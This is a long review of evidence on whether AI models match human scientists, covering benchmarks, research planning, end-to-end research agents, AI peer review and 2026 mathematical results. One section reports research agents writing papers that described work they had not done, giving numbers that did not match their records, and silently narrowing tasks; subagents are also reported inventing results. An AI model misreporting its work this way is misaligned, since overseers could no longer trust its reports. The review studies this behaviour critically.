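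A model used to judge whether other models are right may share their misconceptions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) has the same problem on GPQA. Its statistical method looks for questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the key, and it flags 6 of 165 Diamond questions. The keys to those questions may be wrong, but it is equally possible that the strong models chose a tempting wrong option, since GPQA's question writers included such options on purpose.

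Either way, six in 165 is 3.6%, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.3%, missed 3.7%. Differences between models that score this high could come mostly from the answer keys.

Faulty answer keys make models look weaker than they are by lowering their scores. They also lower the experts' scores, which lets models pass the human baseline too early. The GPQA specialists' score rose nine points, to 74%, once their own retrospective corrections counted. Against that higher baseline, o1-preview would have fallen just short and o1 would still have passed.

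### Did the people try hard enough?

Unlike people, a model puts the same effort into question 198 as into question 1. Leelawat and Griffin paid their students the London Living Wage for the time they spent, so that nobody had a reason to rush, and doubled the pay of the best scorer on each case. They later suspected that the prize had discouraged students who thought they couldn't win.

The students who took longer did much better. Spending 75 minutes on a case instead of 50 was associated with a score 0.60 higher. Adding that to the average student's 1.43 gives 2.03, about level with o3. There were only five players, and the slower ones may simply have been better detectives. The result therefore does not show that more time would have closed the gap, though that is a serious possibility.

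OpenAI's announcement does not report how many experts set the GPQA Diamond baseline, what they were paid or what time limit they had. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments, has a more careful baseline. Its organisers recruited people who had not written the questions and matched each person to tasks in their own subfield. About three-quarters had doctorates. Everyone answered once unaided and again with background material, as the models did.

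Test conditions can also favor the models. OpenAI's announcement places o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on a mathematics qualifying exam, based on a score of 13.9 out of 15. To reach that score, o1 generated 1,000 answers to each problem and a separate scoring program picked among them. Students submit only one answer to each problem, and when o1 had one attempt at each, it averaged 11.1.

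On GPQA Diamond, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, so it was mostly failing the same questions each time. It therefore did not need more tries than the experts to outscore them.

Better human baselines would probably have delayed the crossing, but they would not have prevented it, because even a better-paid or more patient expert could score at most slightly higher than a model that gets 96%.

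### Questions chosen because someone can mark them

The more serious objection is about which questions get into a test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional approach as using text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can solve within hours. It calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and describes this whole approach as obsolete.

Models can do worse when even one of these conditions is relaxed. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. People could apparently do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI tested this only informally.

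Easy marking may matter most, because it helps with training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and a question with a set answer provides one. If easy marking does matter most, models should improve fastest on the questions that are easiest to put in a benchmark, and a forecaster who looks only at benchmarks will overestimate progress on everything else.

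OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad-style questions with short answers and 60 research questions of the sort that a scientist might meet in the middle of a project. GPT-5 marks each research answer out of ten, using a scheme that includes points for intermediate steps. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions.

GPT-5.2's 25% is the share of its answers that earned at least seven points, the passing mark, so it may have done more than a quarter of the work. A model that earned six points on every question would score 0%. The writers also discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's own models handled well, which lowered those models' scores. More time to think raised GPT-5.2's score from 18% to 25%, but the older GPT-5 did just as well.

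Wang and colleagues gave neither set of questions to people, so the scores can't show whether models are olympiad champions but poor researchers. A score of 25% could be below or above a typical doctoral student's. The team designed the research questions to take at least three to five hours. When TIME showed samples to scientists, a chemist thought the simulations for one could take several days, and a plasma physicist recalled spending about three weeks on the mathematics of a similar problem. A fair baseline would need a specialist for nearly every question and weeks of their time. Even then, the specialists would be working on problems someone else had chosen. OpenAI acknowledges in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) that the test does not assess whether a model can come up with a genuinely new hypothesis.

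## Can models carry out open-ended research as well as people do?

Models now do some stages of a research project about as well as working scientists. In a blind comparison, their one-page research plans scored as well as those of graduate students and postdocs, and former journal editors mostly preferred an AI review of a paper to an expert's. But when agents have had to take a whole project from question to finished paper, their work has usually fallen well short of what specialists would accept. Most of these tests did not include people doing the same task in the same time, so it is hard to say how the agents compare with researchers in general.

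### Planning a project

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI plans for eight projects. For each project, a specialist supplied the title, background and goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, and three models available in mid-2025 each wrote one in a single attempt. Four senior researchers and two newer models rated all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

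| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student or postdoc | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4) | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek (V3) | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers rated the average AI plan as highly as the average human plan, although GPT-4o was already a year old. There were only eight human plans, so the standard error on their average score is about 0.2 points, and the comparison could have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point. The reviewers scored clarity, methods, resources and feasibility but not originality, so a plan could score well without being original.

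The AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human plans. They also correctly identified every plan as AI-written or human-written, while the human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. The higher scores may reflect real merits that the human reviewers missed. But many studies of AI research use AI judges to save money, and a preference this large could make a weak research agent look good.

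Working with a model may be no better than working with another person. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals from human–AI teams with proposals from all-human teams, and expert reviewers scored the human–AI proposals 0.04 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.40, so the true difference could be more than half a standard deviation in either direction. The human–AI proposals did better on correctness but worse on feasibility.

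### Choosing what to study

In the physics comparison, the specialists had already decided what to study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that choose their own research questions. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each read five of the agents' papers twice. They gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. There were no human papers for comparison. However, if AI judges tend to favour AI writing, the low novelty marks are more believable.

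Choosing well also means predicting which ideas will work. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. They asked six models to predict whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would appear, and to propose a method of their own. The main results cover only advances that came after a model's training data ended.

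In one question, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain type of drug strengthens pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening the side effects. It answered no because such a narrow finding seemed unlikely to appear by then, but the finding did appear. GPT-5.4 got 49.1% of all the yes-or-no questions right, and the best of the six models got 52.6%. Always answering no would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 did much better when it had to pick the successful method from four options, choosing correctly 79.2% of the time. The methods it proposed itself were detailed and fairly feasible, but they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what scientists did.

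The comparison with people covered 100 advances in AI research. Human participants and GPT-4o received the same background evidence.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen? | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which method will achieve it? | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| When will it appear? (score from 0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so these gaps are partly out of date. On the full set of questions about methods, GPT-5.4 scored 26 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, about the same as the human lead in the table. People may therefore no longer be better at recognising a promising method. On the yes-or-no questions, though, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, so the human lead there may well remain.

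The people also had an advantage that is hard to remove. Many of the advances had already happened when they took part, so someone who follows AI could have a vague sense of what had worked, even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised. And a scientist choosing a project only needs to judge a few ideas she knows well, not forecast the whole field.

### Finding a hidden rule

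Confirmation bias is the habit of testing only what one expects to succeed. Suppose the lists 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 14 both obey a hidden rule. Someone who thinks the rule is "add two each time" might test 20, 22, 24, hear that it fits and feel more confident. But the rule might only be that the numbers increase. To find out, she has to test a list that doesn't fit her hypothesis, such as 1, 2, 10.

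*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment on models of late 2024, tested this with a game. A model was given three lists that obeyed a hidden rule. In each of up to 19 rounds, it wrote down hypotheses, proposed five new lists and was told which of them obeyed the rule. The rules ranged from simple, such as "no repeated numbers", to awkward, such as "an odd number of odd numbers". Eleven models each tried ten rules. Four models found none, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four.

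In about a quarter of cases, usually with small models, the model failed to put its answer in the required format, which has little to do with science. In the rest, the main problem was confirmation bias. The prompt included repeated instructions to try to disprove their own hypotheses, but the models mostly did not. When a test contradicted a hypothesis, some models added a special case instead of dropping the hypothesis.

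It isn't clear that people are much better at this. The experimenters played four informal rounds with one another and found the rule every time, in 2 to 11 turns, but they had designed the game. In the original version by the psychologist Peter Wason, only about 20% of people found the always-increasing rule, which was the easiest of the ten rules in the pilot. Wason had deliberately given them a misleading example, so his result understates how well people would have done in the pilot.

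Some of the pilot's rules had probably appeared in the models' training data. To avoid this, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, invented worlds with their own laws of nature. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five of them, covering physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five laws, unlike any on Earth, and three to six instruments for investigating them. ARIA keeps the details secret so that they do not end up in training data.

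The AI scientist, called Albert, is a single model playing several roles. An explorer takes the first measurements. A theorist then proposes competing hypotheses, a director picks one to test, and a technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. The last three steps repeat until the director thinks Albert has found all the laws or 24 hours have passed. When the notes grow too long for the model to read at once, a chronicler condenses them.

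GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in physics, ecology or genetics, and some of those laws were not found by any model. Scores had risen sharply in the six months before the June 2026 report, so the near-total failure in the number game is no longer a good guide to what models can do.

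ARIA's scoring was generous in some ways, since it counted the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false laws. But it gave no credit for partly correct laws. ARIA reports no human scores. Without knowing how many laws a good doctoral student finds in 24 hours, we can't tell whether three out of five is a poor result or an excellent one.

Rowstron and Chadha also tested how efficiently models experiment. The models had to mix 40 ingredients into the best material they could, and they lost points for each experiment after the first 15. Gemini 3.1, when it could write its own programs, made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. In a real laboratory, where an experiment can take a week, the number of experiments might matter more than the quality of the material.

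### Carrying out the experiments

Reproducing a published study tests whether an agent can do the practical work when someone else has supplied the ideas. In April 2025 OpenAI released PaperBench, which asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent averaged 21%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 27%, while people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

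In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite work from the same year in which agents reproduced published research far better than they could two years earlier. Their own agents did all the engineering for new studies.

This applies to research on a computer. For physical experiments, the best evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks without human help. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

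The trial measures how much models from mid-2025 helped novices, not how well the models reason. A novice may be unable to carry out a model's sound advice, or may never think to ask for it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they needed to see the techniques done. The models' own mistakes also limited how much they helped, since on one task they often recommended the wrong materials.

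Final completion rates were too low to reveal a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues found signs of one. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Two unpublished research questions

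To test a whole project, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two research papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to review the agent's work. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the problem. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other sought a way to detect when the data given to a prediction model has changed in character.

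Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days for each question, $3,000 for their own running costs, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. They did the engineering very well. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. Most of the study's coauthors who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

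The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the data paper 1, a strong rejection. They had liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, but the research went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

The agent working on changing data considered six approaches, tested them on small or artificial examples and gave up on all six within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none would work. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on its first method after five hours, having seen a fairly good result from it.

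An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over some fifteen rounds, seeing only the paper each time, and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, which made the papers more accurate but less interesting. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also forgot their instructions as the days passed, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

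The coauthors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on an early idea. The setup may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure. To test whether the software around the model was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it could run large enough experiments, and again contributed nothing new.

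The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several of the study's organisers also disclose that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These biases might lower a score by a point, but they probably did not reduce the scores of two good papers to 1 and 2. The reviews and some of the logs are public, so others can check them.

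The choice of human comparison matters more. The original teams spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. They also produced papers that Kirgis and colleagues considered high-quality, which most people who attempt research cannot do. A new doctoral student given six days and the same question might also have earned a 2. The agents clearly did worse than the successful teams, but two projects are too few to show whether they did worse than a typical researcher would.

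### The same trouble with newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, run in the autumn. Ten scientists, most with links to American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 computational papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted all 15. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit.

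None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. The agents also checked their own work too leniently, kept pursuing bad approaches and narrowed the task without saying so. They could have worked for weeks, but the average paper took about 14 hours.

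In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their final papers. Subordinate agents invented or distorted a result five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. So a simple instruction may prevent some of these failures. The standards also differed, because in the larger test a single failed item meant failing the integrity check.

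Human papers could also fail under such a strict rule. If a good human paper had an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 40 conditions, it would meet all of them only about 30% of the time. But the agents knew the conditions in advance, and at a 30% pass rate about 40 of the 135 papers would have passed. GPT-6 Astra marked the papers, including its own, so its lead deserves some caution.

### Papers that passed peer review

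A few AI-written papers have satisfied human reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, in The Brighter Side of News, one paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The developers then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the developers said none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

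Zochi, a system from the company Intology, did better. It produced a paper that was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

These acceptances place some AI papers within the range of published human work, but they reveal little about how often an agent can produce such papers. The AI Scientist's developers chose which of its papers to submit, and generating another paper costs little, so even an agent that rarely succeeds could win an acceptance by trying often. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

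### Judging the result

Models do best against people at reviewing a finished paper. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers. The papers ranged from statistical analyses to qualitative studies. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with the human one and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones.

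The editors' verdict is more convincing, since AI judges may favour AI writing, but it covers only ten pairs. The result is impressive because the human reviewers had good pay and clear instructions, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the human reviews as high or very high quality. But in an earlier comparison of 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open, people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. AI reviewers also tend to focus on technical validity more than novelty, according to research summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). A journal that relied on them might therefore publish papers that are more technically sound but less novel.

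Good AI reviews did not save the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations, because listing a paper's faults is only part of judging it. The AI reviews mentioned the faults that the human authors thought fatal, but they also listed many small ones, and the agents treated all of these as about equally important. The reviews were also too lenient, usually recommending a weak rejection for papers that the human authors rejected outright. A good supervisor would have told the agents on the second day to start again instead of polishing what they had.

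### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet this definition and still fail the shadow evaluations, where nobody defined the steps or gave directions along the way.

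In OpenAI's own measurements, a program classified whether agents had succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people stepped in more often as tasks became more complex.

Human interns need supervision too, and OpenAI doesn't say how often a supervisor would step in if an intern did the same work. A researcher might have intervened to correct a serious error, or only because she had changed her mind about what she wanted. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He sees this work closely, but his employer sells the model.

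OpenAI next aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.

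## Have models made discoveries that only strong scientists could make?

Models have made such discoveries in mathematics. During 2026, they settled several famous problems that strong mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But people had already stated those problems, and computers could check many of the answers, so the discoveries are weaker evidence about the rest of science.

At the start of 2025 it was hard to name anything a language model had discovered. Patel had asked a scientist he was interviewing why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things caused the same symptom and spot a cure. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the puzzle that February. Its author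 had once quipped that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but was now less sure. The essayist Gwern suggested that models might need to "daydream", combining ideas without being asked.

The first big claim of a breakthrough was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026).

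### Points one unit apart

The first widely accepted breakthrough came in May 2026, also on an Erdős problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs, and mathematicians had long believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement for large *n*. An internal OpenAI model found a better one. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026), the model built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space, where special symmetries put more pairs at the same distance, and then flattened it onto the plane.

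OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that one of them would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, if a person had written it. Another, Will Sawin, soon improved on the construction. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques were used to solve other important problems within days.

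### The Jacobian conjecture

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u*, *v* − *u*²). Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

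On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 216-character counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is a map in three variables whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but it sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-variable case. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

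The counterexample is far easier to check than to find, because a computer can calculate the determinant and substitute the points in moments. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had independently verified it with proof-checking software by 20 July (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The result is not in doubt, but it is unclear how much of the search the model did alone, since Alpöge is an expert who could have steered it.

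### A group that is not sofic

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a group that is not, along with nine other results. An early version of GPT-6 Astra had found all ten arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Lean proofs left no step unproven.

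OpenAI also exaggerated when it said the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The key step in the group result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, made a more serious complaint about another of the ten results, on packing balls in high dimensions. He said its main argument came from a 2016 paper of his, which the manuscript had not properly cited. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised to update the manuscript.

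The proof may also have required a less exceptional model than it first seemed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same theorem in ordinary chats. If they did so without finding the published proof online, they had not proved it earlier mainly because nobody had tried them on it.

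### Navier–Stokes and a disputed head start

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spins ever faster as its core shrinks, until the equations fail after a finite time. The force has to be smooth because the prize problem does not allow the awkward forces that mathematicians had sometimes used to make fluids behave oddly, as Quanta Magazine explains.

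This took far more computation than the August results. OpenAI had heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it ran an unreleased model on all six that were still open. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. According to OpenAI, as quoted on Willison's weblog, the agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

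GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. This is strong evidence that each step follows from the earlier ones, but Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem the Clay Institute posed.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models. The rumours alone gave a small head start, because they suggested that some of these problems could be solved.

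In November researchers announced AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and of a Navier–Stokes problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026), specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof, but nobody outside the team has checked the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that no person has read in full. If the Riemann proof is correct, it is more important than any of the results above, though it is less clear how much of the work the model did.

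### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related math results from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%, but this is a rough estimate because some groups report progress rather than a solution.

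OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without a Lean proof.

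The results vary greatly in importance. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win "an instant Fields Medal". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal check. A count of 372 therefore overstates how much mathematicians learned, but a few of the results would make a human mathematician's career.

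### A test that counts the failures

Companies choose which successes to announce. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the announcements usually leave out the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the answer was already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark designed to supply this information. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

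Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two concerned colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it were almost two-colourable. Astra showed that if "almost" is defined strictly enough, three colours always suffice. The work took 15 hours and cost $218.

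Epoch AI, which ran the test, then let Astra make more attempts with larger budgets.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (colouring) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős made the first conjecture in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of members has a different total. He thought that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that in large enough sets the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

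These attempts cost over $220,000 in total and left 63 of the 68 conjectures unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that breakthroughs of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon". But Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Bloom estimates that before August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

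A score of 3% is higher than the human score on the same problems, which was zero because Bloom left out every problem that people had already solved. Mathematicians given $300 worth of their own time would almost certainly have solved none either. The Lean requirement also lowers the models' scores. OpenAI's proof about points one unit apart was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

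The First Proof project better shows how models compare with working mathematicians. Its contributors supplied problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems. Expert referees, who did not know which system had written each answer, passed at least one answer on seven of the ten. The models could therefore do much of what these mathematicians had done, once someone had stated the problem.

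### Has discovery sped up overall?

Individual breakthroughs could be spectacular without changing how fast a field advances. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, looked for a change of pace in public records around January 2026. It counted every discovery, whether or not AI had helped. These are some of its series:

| Series | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
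| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions on Ben Green's list of 100 problems | Just under 2 a year | 3 by August, one of them partial |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No faster |

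The clearest increase is in the number of software vulnerabilities found, although most of the extra flaws may not be serious. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, discoveries marked as involving AI were more often of low severity than other discoveries. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited also grew much more slowly than the number found, but attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after it is found.

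METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. The number of papers could double without any increase in important results, and lists of famous problems are too short to show a trend. METR published its note before OpenAI's September and October results, which strengthen the case for an acceleration.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, here meaning making algorithms faster or better. Its seven series include data compression, matrix multiplication and contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had set some records in these contests, but the overall pace had not clearly changed. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried.

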